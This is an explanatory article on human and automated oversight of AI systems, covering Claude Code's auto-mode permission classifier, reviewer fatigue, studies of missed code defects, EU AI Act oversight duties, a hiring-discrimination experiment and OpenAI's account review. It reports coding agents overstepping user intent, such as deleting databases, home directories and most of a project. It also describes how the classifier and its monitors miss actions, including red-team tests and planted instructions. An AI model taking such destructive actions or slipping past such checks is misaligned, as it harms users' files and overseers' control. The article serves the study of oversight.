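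A plan is easier to judge than a permission prompt because it describes the work in ordinary language and comes before dozens of small steps. Most permission prompts show a raw command on one line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies this as the case where the reviewer gets the least information. A programmer may know what the command does in general but not what it will do to the files on this machine.

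Experienced users seem to respond by monitoring the agent instead of approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. This saves their attention for moments when something looks wrong, but may not leave them time to intervene, since the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds to delete a database.

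### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result, because auto mode lets Claude work longer without stopping, which makes the company's models more useful for large tasks. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to recognise or whether they resembled examples the classifier had already been given.

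The setting may have made the testers perform worse than programmers would at work. They had no projects of their own to lose, and they may not have known which commands were normal in an unfamiliar test environment. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so these commands should have been easier to catch than an agent's plausible mistakes. Programmers who spend all day in their own code might be more careful and better at recognizing abnormal commands, or they might be more used to approving whatever the agent proposes.

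The announcement also gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so readers can't tell whether they had trouble recognizing harmful commands or were reluctant to object. If they rejected one harmless command in a thousand, *d′* would be about 2.0, and reluctance would be the main problem. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands, *d′* would be about 0.8, and they could barely tell harmful commands from harmless ones. Clearer prompts would help more in the second case. Neither value of *d′* means much for people who click without reading.

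The classifier's 89% also doesn't account for false alarms, since a filter that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic has published a false alarm rate for the classifier, but it comes from an earlier test on other people's work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only data from users who had agreed to share it. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary use than the experiment was, but users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have been doing safer work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions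 more often in that mode.

Even so, the testers' 13.6% may overstate the review that auto mode replaces. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off, so the alternative to the classifier in those sessions was no review.

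### How the classifier decides

The classifier doesn't review actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. When the agent tries to run a shell command or contact an outside service, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent might produce a persuasive justification for a bad action, and the classifier should judge the action alone. The classifier also doesn't receive the text of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

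In one example, adapted from the company's incident log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent finds branches on a shared server and issues a command to delete them. A classifier first checks the command with a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags the command, the classifier reasons through the same information before deciding. It blocks this command because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

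After a block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, which is much less serious than a reviewer wrongly holding back a doctor's reply.

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use and for 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted.

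| | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check blocks about 40 in 10,000 harmless actions, down from about 850, but it also lets more unwanted ones through. The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample omits unwanted actions that nobody noticed.

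In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. A careful user has an advantage here because they know what they meant, while the classifier has to infer it. Anthropic therefore writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who checks every action carefully, and that it doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

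Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which attacked it with synthetic cases. The miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The test used deliberately ambiguous tasks, which made it quite unlike ordinary traffic.

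Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In the August announcement, Anthropic still told users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Checking the finished code

An agent can run only safe commands and still produce a program that does the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab, tested whether programmers notice. The 36 participants each had to use a coding agent to complete six short Python programming tasks, which involved software a gym might use, such as class timetables and members' bills.

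In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained an obvious error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not detect. The instructions told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent before handing over the result.

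Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%), excluding one participant's attempt whose outcome was not recorded. Success varied greatly by task.

| Task | What the faulty code did | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different labels when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
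| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed status instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from further classes after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Timetable | Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |

The overall 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

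Most participants checked the code, so this failure differs from careless clicking on permission prompts. In 65 of the 71 attempts, they went beyond the automatic checks. But in 23 attempts they checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 40, they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They misread the evidence in five cases, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed the defect in the remaining 26 cases, and fixed two other defects without such a targeted test.

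In the billing task, suppose a member pays $40 and then gets a $40 refund. The correct balance is zero, but the faulty code reports $40. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To catch it, the participant has to think of testing a refund, know the correct balance and notice that the result is wrong. Another participant did the equivalent in the tags task, after seeing that the supplied example never tested capital letters.

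More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't, which suggests that experience with agents doesn't replace programming skill.

Participants who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that counted keystrokes or messages to the agent as signs of careful review could therefore rank its reviewers in the wrong order.

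### Attention after a visible failure

An obvious error can make people more suspicious of what the agent does next, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

The second figure comes from only six people and would have changed a lot if a few decisions had gone differently. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after, so the researchers found no overall benefit from seeing one. Still, a quick return to trust would fit what several participants described in interviews and what psychologists have found about people who monitor reliable machines.

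A better-supported improvement came between the two rounds of three tasks. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. Their confidence barely changed and they didn't check more often in the second round, but they recognised defects more often when they did check. Practice with the tasks may account for some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

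As in the doctors' simulated inbox, errors were unusually common (two thirds of the agent's solutions contained one), so the experiment probably overstates how vigilant programmers normally are. But nothing depended on the code, which may have made participants less careful than usual. One participant said that the tasks had felt low-stakes and that they would have checked important work more. The experiment also had no comparison group writing the code without an agent, and some programmers in such a group would surely have merged the back-to-back classes too.

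### When asking more often makes review less safe

If attention runs out, an agent that asks for approval more often may end up less safe. The independent researcher Emre Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model. The reviewer checks perfectly up to a certain capacity *C*, then becomes less reliable with every further request. For request number *n*, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

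*r*(*n*) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)]

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session, and five of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. If it asks a reviewer about all 100, the reviewer stops about 56% of the dangerous ones, or 2.8 of the five on average. If a filter passes on only the 30 most suspicious actions, including four of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops 99% of those four on average, or almost all of them. The filter lets one dangerous action through unreviewed, but the reviewer stops more of them overall by paying attention to the rest.

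In this example, asking less often is safer only if the filter includes more than about 56% of the dangerous actions in the 30 it selects for review. A filter that picked 30 actions at random would include 1.5 dangerous ones on average, and the reviewer would stop fewer dangerous actions than if the agent had asked about everything. Telling an agent to ask less is therefore bad advice when its developer has no reliable way to choose what it asks about.

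Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions that he had chosen for their difficulty and labelled himself. With a capacity of 25, the best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action to the reviewer let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best setting sent 72% of actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

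These results depend on the shape Turan chose for the fatigue curve, which he acknowledges he did not fit to data from people. In his model, a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, but Anthropic's testers performed far worse than that. If the reviewer instead stopped 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% afterwards, asking about all 100 requests would stop about 0.55 of the five dangerous actions, and asking about the filtered 30 would stop about 0.7. Filtering would still help, but well over 80% of the dangerous actions would get through either way.

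It isn't always clear which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. It called 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one. Real programmers may disagree more or less than this, but a setting that suits one team could easily annoy another or fail to protect it.

### Lost and damaged files

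User reports show the consequences of weak approval outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had lost, damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could lead to this. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's whole home directory, for which "~" is also shorthand. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent.

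The way users reviewed actions was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

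Like other incident reports, these can't show how often agents cause such damage or how many prompts users rejected in time. But they help distinguish fatigue from lack of information, because even a well-rested programmer with only one prompt to answer can't see what the script contains.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. The agent can work without asking about each command, and it gets a list of what each command changed so that it can undo its own mistakes. The system still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password cannot be undone. At the end, the user sees all the remaining changes together and accepts or discards them.

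In the team's tests, agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user had not yet decided on them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

Holding changes back makes mistakes easy to reverse, which helps even an inattentive user who notices the loss before accepting the changes. But it also makes the final review more important, and that is where the participants in Singapore missed most of the silent defects. In a list of changes, a condition that merges back-to-back classes is harder to spot than a missing folder, and a user who accepts the condition gets the same fault as before.

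### Replacing the reviewer or supporting them

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by having a classifier decide on routine commands, leaving the user to review important changes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi want developers to redesign agents around what a human overseer needs. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

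They apply Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who supervise agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed the whole loop.

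Some proposals add friction at chosen moments. A programmer might have to write down how they would solve a problem before seeing the agent's plan. The agent could present all its changes together after finishing a logical unit of work. Employers could plant known errors in the agent's output and give a reviewer who misses them a break or a different task. Programmers would also regularly work without AI to maintain their skills, and employers would stop rewarding them only for how much they produce.

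Some evidence supports parts of this. Participants in the Singapore experiment improved after seeing their results, and the more skilled ones caught more defects. One person interviewed before the experiment felt their coding skills were getting rusty because AI generated everything. But Mitchell and colleagues tested none of their proposals on coding agents. They concede that users seem to dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to assess performance.

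One objection is that people learned to use search engines sensibly, so they may learn to supervise agents too. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They agree that better explanations and logs help, but say these won't solve the problem because users seldom study every detail and no interface can fix a shift that is too long. Others expect better-trained models to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues call this an undemonstrated assumption about future progress and point out that current safety rules require oversight.

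The two positions are closer on routine work than they sound. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve attention for decisions that need it, and they support automatic checks, but only for properties that don't require judgement. Anthropic's classifier has to judge whether the user meant to allow an action, and it makes most of its known mistakes in doing so. If only the user can answer that question, the software has to ask, but rarely enough that the user considers each answer.

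Preserving programmers' skill is a weaker reason to keep routine prompts. Clicking "approve" on 97 out of 100 commands probably doesn't teach a programmer much, so they lose little when the prompts disappear. They lose more when they stop writing or reading the code, which can happen with or without the prompts. A trial could test this by randomly assigning teams to auto mode or to a redesigned agent for six months. It would then plant dangerous commands and silent defects, and ask everyone to do some work unaided. Anthropic's study covered single sessions, which are too short to measure a loss of skill.

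For routine commands, the evidence so far favours the classifier over approval as most people practise it. Even if its true catch rate were half the 89% that Anthropic reports, it would still be more than three times the testers' rate. The case for supporting the programmer is stronger for finished code. A classifier that blocks destructive commands is not designed to catch a billing program that ignores refunds, so somebody has to know the task well enough to test for that. Auto mode may also give programmers more code to review, since Anthropic reports that users who adopted it on team and enterprise plans deliver about 25% more pull requests.

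## The European duty of human oversight and an experiment with 1,400 professionals

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools that help choose employees, students or borrowers. The doctors and programmers in the earlier experiments instead reviewed AI output because a hospital or a software company had arranged the work that way.

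### What the law requires

The Act divides the duty between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider may build some oversight measures into the system and leave others to the deployer, but it must identify both kinds before the system goes on sale.

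Under Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the overseer must also be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, monitor it for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. The overseer must be able to interpret an output correctly, disregard or reverse it, decide not to use the system, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

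Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider about risks they discover. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide for companies, suggests that staff who use a recruiting tool should be able to override any automatic rejection.

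The Act sets a required number of overseers for only one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have verified it separately. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, stresses that a countersignature is not enough, and notes exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

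Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company could appoint a trained overseer with full authority to stop the system, and that person could still miss most of its errors. The trial with physicians trained in AI in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias may not help much either.

### When the duties apply

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

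| Date | High-risk systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | Systems embedded in products that EU safety law regulates, such as lifts and toys |

The duties generally apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that bought a tool in 2026 could therefore use it for years without having to meet the duties.

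The older General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. In the Schufa case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign off on the score.

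National authorities have begun to explain Article 14 to companies. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, devotes its *Human Oversight Guideline* to the article. The guideline refers to the June 2024 text of the Act, so companies need to check it against the 2026 amendments.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain gets 300 applications for a store manager job and buys a tool to rank them. This is an employment use, so the December 2027 date applies. The provider would have to tell the chain, for example, that the tool gives unreliable scores to people with foreign qualifications or gaps in their careers. It would also have to explain what a score means, and let a recruiter change the order or switch the ranking off. The chain would have to choose a recruiter who knows what store managers do, train her to use the tool, and allow her to depart from the ranking.

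The recruiter reads the top 30 applications and notices that the fourth applicant lacks a required qualification. The tool ranked a strong applicant 212th because he had spent three years caring for a parent. She never opens his application, so she doesn't notice the problem and has no reason to use her power to reverse the decision.

She may also miss discrimination because it often shows only across many decisions. If half of the equally suitable applicants are women, a fair process would produce a shortlist of 30 with 12 or fewer women nearly one time in five. Across ten such shortlists, it would produce 120 or fewer women among 300 people only about one time in 3,000. The chain could find this pattern just by counting, even if the recruiter could defend every individual choice.

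### The hiring and lending experiment

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals prevent discrimination when they are free to reject an AI system's advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account, and a shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, covers the same experiment.

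The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring scenario, applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the lending scenario, each received a loan of 100 units, which an imaginary project turned into 300, and decided how much to pay back. These tasks gave the researchers a record of who had performed well or repaid the most.

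They then used the results to train two kinds of recommendation system. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality. Both kinds displayed a grade for each applicant and for the characteristics behind it. Neither was a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how people respond to fluent arguments from a language model.

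In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair system and 477 had a generic one. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

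Even when a system graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The study's abstract says that overseers were "equally likely to follow advice" from the fair and the generic systems, which could suggest that they obeyed both, but an earlier summary, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), says that they "largely ignored AI advice".

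Ignoring the advice also cost them money. The table shows the average performance of the applicants they chose and of those the system recommended.

| | Loan repaid, in units | Sums solved |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: participants' choices | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Fair AI: participants' choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI: recommended applicants | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI: participants' choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
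| Generic AI: recommended applicants | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. The AI systems' advantage may be inflated because the researchers did not test the systems on a separate set of applicants. Following the generic system's recommendations would have earned participants the most money, so they had a financial reason to accept its discriminatory advice.

### How the advice changed discrimination

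A small influence on each choice changed the pattern of discrimination. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans overall. The preference for women disappeared with the fair system and, according to the conference paper, became a preference for men with the generic system. The full report describes the generic system's overall effect more cautiously, as a weaker preference for women, and finds the reversal among male participants.

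The results for nationality were worse. The generic system made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the change was largest among Italian participants, who had shown no such bias without AI. The fair system did not remove German participants' bias against Italians. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with either system as without AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Article 14 mentions only automation bias, yet an overseer can also do harm by rejecting good advice. The participants may have behaved differently from the programmers who approved dangerous commands partly because of the task. Choosing either applicant took the same effort, whereas a programmer who rejects a command has to find another way to finish the job.

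Participants overrode the fair system as often as the discriminatory one, so a company would have been wrong to treat their frequent overrides as proof of independent judgement. Asking them about the system would not have revealed the problem either. Those with the discriminatory system rated it as fair as the others rated theirs, and how much people said they relied on the advice was unrelated to how often they followed it.

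The experiment tested only part of what the Act requires. Participants had no training in when to override advice, and nobody had made them responsible for preventing discrimination. Their situation was closer to that of staff whose employer gives them the power to reject advice and little else.

### Company interests and personal norms

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. Some accepted discriminatory advice if it fitted their employer's strategy. When asked about fairness, one finance professional wanted to know whose perspective to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The same person found a recommendation based on gender and nationality understandable from a statistical point of view. Others said their decision would depend on company policy.

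That policy was often unclear. In the main experiment, 71% of the professionals said their company had a diversity policy, but most of those interviewed did not know whether theirs had an organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI. Interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

Participants also had their own norms. Before making any choices, only 17% rated an applicant's gender as irrelevant, and only 10% said the same of nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. In the interviews, people believed they could judge individual cases better than AI because they considered how characteristics such as age and education interact. Gaudeul and colleagues suspect that the opposite may be true, since people often reason in simpler ways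 than they think.

Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but their answers suggest why the power to override may achieve little. An employee who thinks the company wants the discriminatory choice has no reason to reject it.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to do things they generally can't do, according to the evidence. The promise of a human check makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing its faults. When someone is harmed, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision.

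"Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," says Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

Human oversight can become a formality, as it did in Polish job centres. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they could get. Advisers had the authority to change the category, so the government could say that a human made the final decision. But according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

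When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the person overseeing it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators criticised Uber for doing too little to ensure that its drivers paid attention, but prosecutors charged only the driver. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

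Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the system before the agency could use it.

The AI Act partly answers this objection. Human oversight is only one of its requirements, and Article 10 also obliges providers to examine their training data for biases. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on companies and public bodies, so an employer can't fulfil them by blaming an employee who lacked the time or authority. But the Act doesn't require a deployer to show, before using a system, that its overseers catch errors, so a company could still wrongly assume that having overseers provides protection.

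### What a person can do that a score cannot

The best argument for human oversight comes from unusual cases and appeals. Suppose a self-employed electrician applies for a loan after an operation has kept her off work for four months. The model's data show an unexplained fall in income. A loan officer can ask about it, read the hospital's letter and look at the contracts she has signed since. One participant in the JRC interviews described working this way, with staff able to depart from a recommendation if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their judgement. HIIG, a German research institute, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

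A rejected applicant also needs somebody who can listen to an objection, change the decision and answer for it. *Better together*, a legal article on oversight under the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside equal treatment. By that standard, a model with equal error rates for men and women can still be unfair to the electrician if there is nobody to hear an objection.

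The JRC experiment doesn't refute this defence, because participants saw the same characteristics as the system and couldn't speak to applicants. They had to predict performance from a short list of facts, a kind of task where a statistical model has the advantage. Some told the researchers they would have wanted a CV or more information about a person's circumstances.

The defence also doesn't show that people use this freedom fairly. A loan officer who can take an operation into account can also be more sympathetic to customers from his own country. Appeals help only the people who make them, and the supermarket applicant ranked 212th may never appeal if he doesn't know that his years as a carer counted against him. The defence is therefore a better argument for real appeals, with enough time for each, than for having somebody confirm every score. It is also fair to hold people accountable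 only for what they could have known and changed.

### The Supervisor's recommendations

The EDPS accepts much of Green's criticism. It warns that reliance on overseers can legitimise defective systems, and says that systems that violate fundamental rights should be prohibited rather than left for reviewers to correct. For other systems, it adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to judge an output, the freedom to act, and intentions that suit the role. The first three correspond fairly closely to the Act. The fourth is harder to secure by law, and the interviews raise the most doubt about it.

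The EDPS wants employers to support good intentions by protecting staff who override a system and by no longer rewarding speed above accuracy. It cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but performance targets favoured volume, and many employees processed them without a proper check. The case shows how bad incentives can defeat oversight, though it doesn't prove that better incentives would have been enough.

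Some of the recommended measures have experimental support. Research on process control has found that people rely less blindly on automation after experiencing its failures during training. The supermarket could let its recruiter practise on past rankings that contained serious mistakes. The EDPS also suggests that people record their own judgement before they see the system's, as the physicians who used CORA did. A recruiter would have to read applications before the tool ranked them, so she could do this only for a small share.

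The evidence on explanations is mixed. In one study that the EDPS cites, they reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was simple. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation that was easy to understand but limited. The JRC's systems also displayed reasons for their grades, but participants still followed the fair and discriminatory systems equally often.

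The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. If each reviewer misses 70% of harmful decisions and they err independently, both will miss only 49%. But two recruiters who share the same preferences, or work for the same manager, will often make the same mistake. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second prevents copying, but not the errors that come from shared norms.

An organisation with too many decisions to review can check a sample. The supermarket's recruiter might read a random 20 of the 270 applications below the top 30. If the tool had badly misjudged ten of the 270, she would have about a 54% chance of reading at least one of them. The EDPS points out that sampling does not protect people outside the sample. It therefore recommends larger samples for risky or uncertain decisions and channels through which affected people can report mistakes.

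Auditors should also test the overseers. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images that airport screeners examine and immediately shows them whether they caught each one. An employer could do something similar with invented applications. Counting how often overseers agree with a system is less informative. Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, but this doesn't prove they were careless, just as the programmers' high approval rate didn't prove that they were.

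The EDPS supports most of these measures with reasons or examples rather than data on how much harm they prevent. It calls for standard ways to measure how well human oversight works, so that regulators can tell whether overseers detect and correct errors. The new dates give employers more than a year to run such tests before Articles 14 and 26 apply to their recruitment tools.

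## OpenAI's review of ChatGPT conversations and the Tumbler Ridge case

The recruiters, doctors and programmers in the earlier cases judged a system's output, but reviewers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also have to decide from what a user typed whether that person might hurt somebody. In June 2025 they reviewed the account of a user who had described scenes of gun violence. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police, and in February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

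### From a flagged conversation to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review process. OpenAI published it after the shooting, so the process in June 2025 may have differed. Automated systems first search users' messages and behaviour for signs of harm. They include classifiers, models that reason about a conversation, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

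When a system flags an account or conversation, trained reviewers read it together with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. Suppose a user asks how past school shooters got their weapons. The reviewer can dismiss the flag if the rest of the conversation is an outline for a history essay, or pass the case on for closer study if the user has also asked when a particular school unlocks its doors.

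For a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Staff investigate a small share of cases more thoroughly, using structured criteria to assess the risk and consulting mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have mentioned a target, a method and a time.

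OpenAI handles self-harm differently. ChatGPT is supposed to direct users in distress to crisis lines and people they trust. If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, the company may notify the parent.

This is after-the-fact review, but it can still prevent violence that the user has only begun to plan, provided that somebody acts on it.

### What outsiders can check

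OpenAI has published little about how well its reviewers do this work. The April description doesn't give the number of reviewers, the miss rate, the false alarm rate or the structured criteria. In its 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, OpenAI says that staff usually review violations that can lead to a ban and that internal experts regularly check their work, but it gives no error rate for these decisions. It reports a 42% improvement on an internal test for its automated moderation model, but that figure compares two versions of the model and doesn't show how many harmful messages either version missed.

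The EU law also requires information about the staff who moderate content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company supplies its figures for EU users in standardised data files. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so independent auditors will have to examine its compliance every year and regulators can demand data. Neither measure covers a decision about a user in Canada.

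OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, along with 126,597 reports that OpenAI sent to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. The page does not include the number of referrals to the police about violence, but on 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 such referrals between July and September.

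At its early 2026 pace, OpenAI sends about 63,000 child abuse reports every three months, roughly 300 times the number of violence referrals. Child abuse images are illegal in themselves, and software can recognise copies of known ones, whereas a reviewer who reads a violent fantasy has to predict what its writer will do.

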